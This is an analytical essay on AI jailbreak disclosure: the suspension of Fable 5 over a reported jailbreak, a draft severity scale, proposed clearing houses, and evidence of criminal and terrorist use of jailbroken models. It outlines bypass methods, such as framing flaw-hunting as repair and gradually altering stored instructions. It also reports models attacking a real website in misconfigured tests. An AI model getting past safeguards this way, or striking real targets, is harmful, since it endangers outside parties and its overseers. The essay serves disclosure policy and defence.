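A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison, who had written a script to check whether Fable 5 still responded, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Washington time.

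### Three accounts of the same report

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said the jailbreak was minor. The company said a demonstration it had reviewed found a few simple software flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find without a jailbreak. It objected that if "a narrow potential jailbreak" justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

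On 30 June Anthropic named Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 among the less capable models that could find the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which its first statement hadn't mentioned. Every model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

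The best-known account of the administration's position came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the start of his post on X and summarises the rest. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks thought it was hard to call such a bypass anything but serious.

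Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so it isn't a first-hand account of the negotiations. Anthropic's side disputes part of it. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model, but Herrera and Nolan's source, who was familiar with Anthropic, said the ultimatum came without warning. Nobody has published a record of the calls that would settle this.

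Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty expert who had criticised NDAs, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. She sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had presented a search for security flaws as ordinary repair work. They tested this approach on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted some, and still had to do several steps by hand.

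Moussouris didn't consider this a bypass. People who defend computer systems need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she argued that removing that ability would make the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that Fable 5 wasn't uniquely good at this work. Moussouris acknowledged that most of them hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about this jailbreak.

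The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic and Moussouris judged the answers Amazon's researchers obtained, which do seem unremarkable. Sacks was worried about what else the technique might get out of a model with Mythos's abilities. Testing it on known or planted flaws reveals little about that risk, because weaker models find such flaws too. The obvious next test would have been to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

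The government may also have had reasons for the suspension besides the jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the administration was acting on security grounds at all, given its open hostility to Anthropic. If officials had several reasons to act, agreeing on the severity of one jailbreak might not have prevented the suspension.

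### What the fix achieved

Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and others might get past the classifier more often.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Moussouris had correctly predicted that defenders would have harmless requests blocked, but she was wrong that nobody could meaningfully block the behaviour. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos and would have to work with the restricted model.

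The benefit to the public is less clear. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so an attacker looking for those flaws is hardly worse off. The classifier would matter more if someone used the technique to look for flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find.

### Telling a government before there is a fix

Amazon followed the first step of coordinated disclosure by telling Anthropic. Unusually, a government with the power to stop the product found out before Anthropic had time to respond.

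Involving a government early can help. Officials can get an answer from a company that ignores researchers, as xAI seemed to ignore Barton-Cooper. They may know from intelligence reports that criminals are already using an attack. They can also test a fix, which the finder may not be able to afford, and warn other companies with the same problem.

But Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence. The company had to work out for itself that Amazon's report was probably the cause. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could have kept some of the people best able to improve the safeguards from using the model.

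Herrera and Nolan report that officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. But Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every attack, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). A government that demands a fix should therefore say what would count as one, such as a maximum attack success rate on a set of tests.

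The suspension could make people less willing to report jailbreaks. An Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5. Many security researchers rely on these models for their own work, and some will keep quiet if reporting a minor weakness can end everyone's access to a model within a day.

A finder should normally tell the developer first, and give any government agency the same written evidence at about the same time. Going straight to a government makes sense when somebody is already using the jailbreak to cause serious harm, or when the developer doesn't answer. As far as the published accounts show, neither was the case here.

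If an attack works on many companies' models, a government would also have to decide which companies to act against. An administration official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, since a jailbreak can't unlock abilities that a model doesn't have. It also means that one company could lose its product over a technique that works just as well on its competitors' models.

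Since the suspension, Anthropic has promised to share its new safeguards for independent testing and to notify the government of "significant jailbreaks," which requires someone to decide which jailbreaks are significant.

### How the severity scale works

When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common way to grade jailbreaks. A few days later it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The draft covers only hacking, so a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon would need a different scale.

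The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is informational, and the other four rise from low (CJS-1) to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
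| Breadth | How many attack tasks the same technique helps with | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

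The scorer first rates capability gain, the draft's term for uplift. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise the scorer adds all four scores, and the total gives a provisional level.

People can raise that level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. The draft gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced one exceptionally dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something that will take a long time to fix. Or it may be much worse when combined with another known weakness.

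*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and a jailbreak that yields only a simple database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The floor is a good idea because a company has an interest in grading jailbreaks of its own models leniently. It stops managers from lowering an embarrassing result after the scores are added up, but they can still argue about the scores themselves. They have the most reason to argue about capability gain, since a zero there makes the other three scores irrelevant.

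Amazon's report would have been hard to score. If other models can do everything that the jailbreak got from Fable 5, as Anthropic says, the jailbreak's capability gain is zero and it rates CJS-0. Someone who shared Sacks's worry about Mythos's abilities would score the gain higher and go on to rate the jailbreak on the other axes. With the scale, the two sides would at least have had a specific question to test over the weekend, instead of arguing about whether the jailbreak was "serious".

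The draft also has no way to account for how useful the same behaviour is to defenders, which was Moussouris's main point. If a company can't block the behaviour without making its model bad at fixing code, a scorer could even raise the level because there is no quick fix.

### The Log4Shell example

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets an AI model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in logging software that a huge number of other programs used. The flaw became public in December 2021.

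Suppose first that this happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw. The jailbreak gives attackers something they could not otherwise get, so its capability gain is above zero and the scorer goes on to the other axes. If the technique finds only this one flaw, its breadth is zero, which lowers the total. But a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed reasons for raising the final level.

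Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so attackers could learn as much from a free tool. The capability gain is therefore zero. The scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing as in the earlier case.

A rating on this scale therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the scorer compared against. It can go out of date quickly, because every new open-weight model may raise the baseline. A rating may also be low because the test was too narrow. If researchers try a technique only on old flaws like Log4Shell, it will score zero even if it could also find unknown flaws.

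### Publication raises the score

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. Its discoverability score is zero while a trusted finder keeps it confidential, but rises to the maximum once it is public. That may increase the total score enough to move the jailbreak up a level.

This is reasonable, since more people can use a public jailbreak. But a company that sorts its reports by severity would put a confidential jailbreak below an identical public one, and might take longer to fix it. That would give the finder a reason to publish. Schneier described the same pressure in software twenty years ago.

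Companies could avoid this by giving each report two severity ratings, one for the present and one for the day after publication, so the finder could see how much difference publication would make. The finder would have a good reason to withhold the prompt if the rating jumped from medium to critical, but little reason for a long embargo if it stayed the same.

Partial publication should have a smaller effect. Mitchell reports that the discoverability axis has a middle step for techniques that people can find with a standard amount of testing. Announcing only that a jailbreak exists would probably leave the score near zero, while describing the general idea might raise it to the middle step. For a simple jailbreak, the description might be as useful to an attacker as the prompt.

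For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the reporting channels around the clock. But neither the outline nor the draft specifies how long a finder should wait at each severity level before publishing.

### No score for the number of companies

None of the four axes measures how many companies a jailbreak affects, and breadth refers only to the number of attack tasks. A technique that works only on Fable 5 could therefore get the same rating as one that also works on GPT-5.5, Gemini and Grok.

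In its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the jailbreak company 0DIN scores techniques from 0 to 10. The score takes account of how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are.

The number of companies affected may not belong in a severity score. An attacker needs only one model that will help, so a jailbreak of the most capable model can be more dangerous than one that works on ten weaker ones. The number matters more for deciding whom to warn and how long an embargo should last. A separate label, such as "works on models from at least four developers", would record this without changing the score.

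The draft's baseline is also a problem, because capability gain counts as low if other widely available models can do the same thing. Suppose models from five companies all refuse to write a dangerous program, but a single jailbreak makes all of them write it. Each company could say that the other four models already offer this ability, and all five could score the jailbreak at zero, which would be absurd. The scale should compare a jailbroken model only with what attackers can get from other models without the same jailbreak.

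### Criticism and a second proposal

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber offers the most detailed criticism. It broadly welcomes the scale but argues that the scale should also account for what systems and data the model can reach and what it can do without human approval. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

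A developer can't know this for every customer, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. The newsletter's author expects that most won't, because most organisations never adjusted their software severity scores. US federal agencies relied on those scores for years to decide what to patch first, but CISA has replaced them with a method that also accounts for whether attackers are using a flaw and how exposed the affected system is. Jailbreak ratings could cause the same trouble if governments start treating a single number as an instruction.

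Resilient Cyber also objects that AI companies would own the scale used to grade their own models. Its author would prefer an independent owner, ideally OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented in it, so moving the scale there would reduce but not remove the companies' influence.

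In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades them on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, and is modelled on the severity score used for software vulnerabilities. These criteria resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. A forum of several developers is a better owner of a rating system than one company, but the developers would still be grading themselves.

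### GPT-5.6 and the bare finding

Eight days after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. It had first limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the White House cleared the wider release on 8 July.

The model's system card, a developer's report on its safety tests, came out with the public release. It disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking, some of which worked for long tasks the model carried out as an agent. The institute had "often developed" them "within hours", according to the passage quoted in *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. OpenAI did not say how the jailbreaks worked.

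The institute's finding seemed much more serious than Amazon's. Amazon's jailbreak was narrow and let the model find flaws that other models could also find. The institute's jailbreaks were universal and covered exploit development, so they would score higher for breadth and probably for capability gain. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale as planned, while Fable 5 had been unavailable for more than two weeks.

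There may be good reasons for the difference. The institute had privileged access before release, and OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards afterwards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 held in FAR.AI's tests that July. Officials may also have thought GPT-5.6 Sol less capable than Mythos. But officials haven't published a standard that would explain both decisions, and *Policy Pulse* points out that they decided both cases at their own discretion.

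OpenAI's way of disclosing the jailbreaks was sensible. Attackers learned that the model had weaknesses, which they would have assumed anyway, and that experts with special access could find them in hours. Customers also learned not to rely on the safeguards alone. A developer could make such a notice more useful, without helping anyone rebuild the attack, by adding a severity level, the model version the testers used and the result of a retest on the released version.

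## Proposals for a shared body to receive and pass on reports

Someone with a jailbreak that works on a dozen companies' models may have to send a separate report to each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in all the forms could take a day or more. Several groups have therefore proposed a shared body that would take one report and pass it to everyone affected.

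No organisation yet does all of this for jailbreaks. CERT/CC comes closest, but its 2025 notice included no severity score and no record of a warning to Microsoft. Six large companies have a private exchange that independent researchers can't use directly. The US government also has a clearing house, but it is for flaws in ordinary software.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed a process called coordinated flaw disclosure. The CVE catalogue covers weaknesses that damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, but a chatbot that explains how to make a poison may damage none of these. They therefore suggested the broader term "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits.

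Each developer would state that purpose and those limits in an extended model card, a document that describes the model. An automated check would help confirm reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The CVE system already has a similar arrangement, in which organisations such as the Apache Software Foundation handle flaws in their own projects first, and people can appeal to MITRE, the non-profit that manages the catalogue.

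A panel would have been useful in 2025, when DeepSeek dismissed a report to CERT/CC as a traditional jailbreak. The panel could have checked DeepSeek's model card to see whether the chatbot was supposed to refuse such requests. But every developer would write its own card, so the same jailbreak might count as a flaw in one company's model and not in another's. Cattell and colleagues propose extending a model's scope to common uses that its developer hadn't foreseen, which would make it harder for developers to avoid reports by writing a narrow card.

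*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 34-author paper that Longpre and Appel summarised in 2025, focused on getting reports to the right people. It called for a standard report form, disclosure programmes at the developers, legal protection for outside researchers, and a centre to coordinate reports of flaws that carry over from one system to another. Someone who found a flaw would fill in one form, and the centre would send it to the affected developers. Some of the researchers who wrote the paper have since built the form.

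### One form for many companies

The form is a website called FLARE-AI, which launched on 1 July 2026. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Only three let people report anonymously. Eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors.

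On the website, the finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal, so the site directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting it. For other flaws, the finder fills in six required fields and can fill in up to 30.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models the finder named. The finder can then choose who gets the report, or download it and send it themselves.

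CERT/CC could receive these reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review each report with an AI security team at the same institute. If the report warrants it, they will arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE number and a public notice. CERT/CC's normal 45-day deadline would presumably apply.

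CERT/CC's review is important because finders don't always know who is affected. Someone who has tried a jailbreak on ChatGPT and Gemini may not know whether it works on Grok, so they won't name Grok in the form. CERT/CC could find out by testing the jailbreak on other models. It tested one on ChatGPT in January 2025, but testing every report on every major model would take far more work.

At launch, FLARE-AI was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Zhu and colleagues invited readers to try it with a test report.

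The suggested recipients also include public databases of AI incidents. A finder who accepts every suggestion might send a working prompt to a public database on the same day as to the developers, which could break the embargo. The website could prevent this by sending databases a version without the prompt, or by delaying their copy until the developers have had time to respond.

### A clearing house that grades and pays

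Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a more ambitious body in August 2026. Their clearing house would accept reports year-round from users and researchers whose identities it had checked. It would grade each jailbreak on a scale that all the leading developers had helped to write, and outside specialists would check the most dangerous answers.

The clearing house would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and everyone would observe a limited embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how long it should last, but they describe a few months as the older norm in software security.

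When the embargo ended, the clearing house would help the finder publish the work and would pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

A shared clearing house would solve the problem that an NDA with one company creates for everyone else. But telling governments and developers at the same time could cause another dispute like the one over Fable 5, because a government could act before any developer had tested the report. The clearing house should grade a jailbreak first, then send everyone the same written evidence.

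The identity check is also a drawback because many jailbreakers work under false names. FLARE-AI lets them stay anonymous. A clearing house needs to know whom it is paying, but it could accept useful reports from anyone.

The developers would have some influence because they would fund the bounties and help write the scale. This arrangement is still better than letting each developer grade jailbreaks of its own models, because a developer would want lenient grades for itself but would have no reason to want them for its competitors.

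### A store of working attacks

The clearing house would be an obvious target for thieves because it would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared data for training classifiers, which would make it especially attractive.

Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports. But every recipient still gets a copy, sometimes by email. If a finder sends a working prompt to twelve companies, a thief only has to break into the least secure one.

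A coordinator could reduce the risk by sending every company a general description and giving the prompt only to a named security contact who needs it for testing. It should restrict access to the models' answers most tightly, and could delete the dangerous ones after the specialists have graded them.

CERT/CC has handled unpublished software flaws since 1988, so the problem a shared body would face is familiar. The risk of sending reports through such a body is probably worth taking for serious jailbreaks, because otherwise some of the affected companies often never hear about them.

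### The companies' private exchange

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Sharing is voluntary and, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, covers jailbreaks.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that the companies had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks under the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published figures on how much the companies share. The agreement provides a way to warn companies privately but doesn't give finders a date after which they can publish.

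Membership is the other limitation. Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the eight companies in CERT/CC's 2025 notice, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X, aren't members.

Companies will share more freely in a small group they trust, so the forum has some reason to stay small. It could still send other developers a general warning and advice on defences. A member worried about leaks could leave out the prompt.

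A more open system could also exclude small developers in practice. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that larger companies will find it easier to connect their software to FLARE-AI's reports. A small developer should be able to get the same report as an ordinary document, with a person to contact for questions.

Telling the developer of an open-weight model isn't enough, because other people run their own copies. FLARE-AI can also send reports to the platforms that host these models. A platform could put a warning on the model's download page, which would help people who run a chatbot for customers. The warning wouldn't stop anyone who wanted the model precisely because its safeguards were weak.

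### The US government's clearing house

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury Secretary to work with other agencies to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The government launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

Gold Eagle's job differs from the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists its tasks as coordinating scans for software vulnerabilities, confirming what the scans find, and getting patches to the people who need them. If someone used a jailbroken model to find a flaw in a bank's software, Gold Eagle could help the bank fix the flaw, but its announced tasks don't cover the jailbreak itself.

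The White House (2026) said at launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the announcement didn't explain how companies would join, what rules would govern sharing or how the government would protect sensitive reports. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

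The government could expand Gold Eagle to cover jailbreaks, but it would first need to answer those questions. It would also need people who can test AI models, which is why CNAS wanted to give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency.

| | FLARE-AI with CERT/CC | Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house | Frontier Model Forum | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send a report | Anyone | Anyone who passes an identity check | Member companies | Unclear at launch; software flaws only |
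| Who assesses it | CERT/CC and the institute's AI security team | The clearing house and outside specialists | The members | Government agencies and industry partners |
| Who hears about it | Recipients the finder chooses, plus companies CERT/CC adds | All affected developers and relevant governments | Other members | Defenders in government and industry |
| How long it stays private | Normally 45 days | A limited embargo of no set length | No set date for publication | Not explained at launch |
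| What the public gets | A notice | The finder's account and statistics for each model | General updates | Not explained at launch |
| Status | Demo in July 2026 | Proposal | In use by February 2026 | In use since July 2026 |

### Four companies and one faulty test

In the summer of 2026, four AI companies had to deal with the same problem without a coordinator. Irregular, a company that tests AI models before release, had run hacking exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and several companies' models attacked the real site.

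| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic starts checking its test records and stops all its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular tells the relevant AI companies |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| By 5 August | OpenAI and Meta disclose their incidents |
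| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after the Wall Street Journal reports them |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company found the problem by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident. Anthropic told Irregular the following Monday. Meta found out from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*.

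The private warnings worked well and reached the companies within days. Irregular knew exactly which customers to call, and it could stop the problem by switching off its own test. Someone with a model-agnostic jailbreak doesn't know exactly which companies to warn and can't stop the problem by switching something off.

Public disclosure went worse, even in this relatively easy case. An Irregular spokesperson said that all the relevant companies had heard about the problem by late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that people had seen the incidents as separate breakouts by different companies' models, when they were largely one problem at one supplier.

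Irregular could have published its account earlier. *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company waited until its customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their own disclosure processes. That is understandable for a company that depends on those customers, but a neutral coordinator would have been freer to publish one account on an agreed date.

But a shared date could also have slowed some of the disclosures. If CERT/CC had started its usual 45 days on 27 July, they would have ended on 10 September, about a week before Google confirmed its incidents but six weeks after Anthropic published. Irregular had already fixed the problem by the time Anthropic published, so a coordinator should have chosen a much earlier date.

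Irregular now wants clearer ways for organisations to coordinate. It also recommends agreeing in advance on how to share sensitive evidence, such as transcripts of what a model did. Companies that share jailbreaks will need the same kind of agreement, because they are unlikely to reach one quickly during an emergency.

### Companies that would rather not know

Companies may worry that a shared body would make them easier to sue. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of being sued could deter developers from documenting their models' risks. A coordinator would keep a record even if companies didn't want one. A company that ignores an email can say that it never reached the right team, but that is harder to claim if CERT/CC has logged the date it sent a warning.

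This might discourage companies from joining, but they can't avoid the record by staying out. CERT/CC can warn any company and publish the date, as it did in 2025 with companies that never gave it a statement. The record can also protect a company that acts quickly by showing that it took the report seriously.

Lawmakers could establish that a company doesn't admit fault by acknowledging a report. Companies would then have less reason to stay silent. People harmed by a jailbreak that a company knew about could still sue, and courts could still consider whether the company ignored the problem after acknowledging the report.

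### When a company doesn't act

CERT/CC can't force a company to fix anything, and neither could the clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. A coordinator can put pressure on a slow software company by publishing the flaw, but publishing a working jailbreak prompt could do too much harm, so the coordinator needs something else to publish to apply that pressure.

The clearing house's statistics could provide this pressure. A hospital choosing between chatbots would want to know if one company usually responds to serious jailbreaks in a week and another takes three months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think the clearing house could give regulators a basis for setting mandatory deadlines.

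Such statistics depend on a clear definition of a fix, which is difficult to write. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, defines a security vulnerability partly as something with a specific and feasible technical fix. It counts universal jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, although developers can rarely fix them completely. The practical result is still sensible, since Transluce generally warns developers about such jailbreaks before publishing.

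A benchmark avoids some of this difficulty because it measures how often attacks work and doesn't need to declare any of them fixed. MLCommons invites outsiders to contribute new techniques to its jailbreak benchmark, so someone who finds an attack could have it tested on many models without contacting each developer. But a benchmark comes out only occasionally, and a report of a dangerous jailbreak shouldn't wait for the next edition.

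A clearing house could measure an attack's success rate on each company's model when a serious report arrived, and again when the embargo ended. If the rate for one company's model had fallen from 90% to 2% and another's was still 90%, the clearing house could publish those numbers without releasing the prompt.

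## What is known about harm and benefit from open attack code

Publishing an attack's success rate without the prompt makes sense only if releasing the prompt would do harm. People who expect harm usually cite cases of terrorists and criminals using jailbroken chatbots. Those cases could support three different claims: that people misuse jailbroken models, that they learned the jailbreak from a published source, or that the misuse wouldn't have happened if nobody had published it.

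There is good evidence of misuse and some evidence that criminals use techniques they find online. There is almost no evidence that a particular crime depended on a publication, but hardly anyone has been in a position to check.

### Boko Haram's training sessions

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, trains its members in jailbreaking. The report is by Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members told her that foreign jihadists ran training sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of them for about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers brought laptops and taught commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak chatbots. If a chatbot refused a request, members asked the trainers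 for help or switched accounts.

Members of two rival factions gave Juelich similar accounts, which is strong evidence of misuse, although the accounts rely on memory and not on chat logs. But some of what they asked for may not have needed a jailbreak. ADF Magazine reports that commanders asked AI how to get motorcycles over the trenches around military bases, which a chatbot might well answer for anyone.

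The accounts include much less detail about where the jailbreaks came from. Members learned them from trainers, who could have learned them from a paper, an online forum or their own experiments. Dominican Republic Post's *'Just ask Grok'* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, says that researchers at Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated a forum where Islamic State supporters shared ways around chatbots' restrictions. Fortune (2025) reported that US lawmakers had heard that Islamic State and al-Qaida hold AI workshops for their supporters.

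In Juelich's study, former Boko Haram members described practical gains from AI, such as more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack the group couldn't otherwise have carried out.

The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, so they concern older models. But *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites newer tests by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government. The office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them.

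### Russian-speaking criminals

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes the best-documented criminal case. In May 2026 the security company found the exposed files of a Russian speaker who was posing as a patriotic American veteran on Telegram, where he had about 17,000 subscribers. He had used a jailbroken Gemini since September 2025 to write posts, run servers and guess passwords. He broke into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets.

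The files are better evidence than an interview because they record what he typed and what Gemini did. They also show that he announced a cryptocurrency token, but the scheme was disrupted before it earned much. Trend Micro concluded that AI had let him do more but had not guaranteed that it would work.

Trend Micro doesn't trace the attacker's jailbreak to any publication. He got past Gemini's safeguards by gradually changing the instructions the model kept between sessions, which is different from copying a prompt out of a paper. In early 2026, Check Point Research saw a similar shift from manipulating a model's answers to abusing the way people configure AI agents.

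He also had alternatives to the jailbreak. He ran one of his chatbots on Venice.ai, a service known for offering uncensored models, and he used stolen passwords and a commercial remote-access tool. Without the jailbreak, he would probably have continued the fraud, but more slowly.

The clearest link between a published technique and a criminal product is the case of another Russian-speaking criminal, who calls himself Trim. Cato Networks (2026) reports that on 13 March 2026 he posted a guide on a cybercrime forum describing six ways around Claude Opus's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* dates the guide to 31 March and says that by 21 June he was selling a hacking tool built on those methods.

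Trim published the guide himself, so no agreement between researchers and AI companies would have stopped him. He may have learned some of the techniques from research, but a guide on a crime forum isn't evidence of that. Selling a tool also doesn't show that anyone used it successfully.

Criminals also have reason to exaggerate, because claims of success, whether true or not, serve as advertising. On 10 June, one claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions within a day of its release, according to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026).

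### What the companies see

AI companies can read their users' conversations, so their threat reports should be the best source on misuse. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts it linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, which had used ChatGPT to help develop malware and password-stealing tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers were using AI more in late 2025 and working more productively as a result.

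Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

These cases show serious misuse of AI, but the AI wasn't necessarily jailbroken. Anthropic describes the espionage group's methods at length and doesn't mention a jailbreak. Hackers may not need one if each request looks like ordinary programming. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones.

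One passage in Anthropic's report bears on whether open publication helps attackers, but does not settle it. In November 2025 the company described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks largely autonomously. Anthropic now says every class of attacker it investigates works this way, and that free software gives anyone much of the same tooling. The timing is consistent with attackers having downloaded that software, copied the method from Anthropic's description, or worked it out themselves as models improved.

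### Where people find jailbreaks

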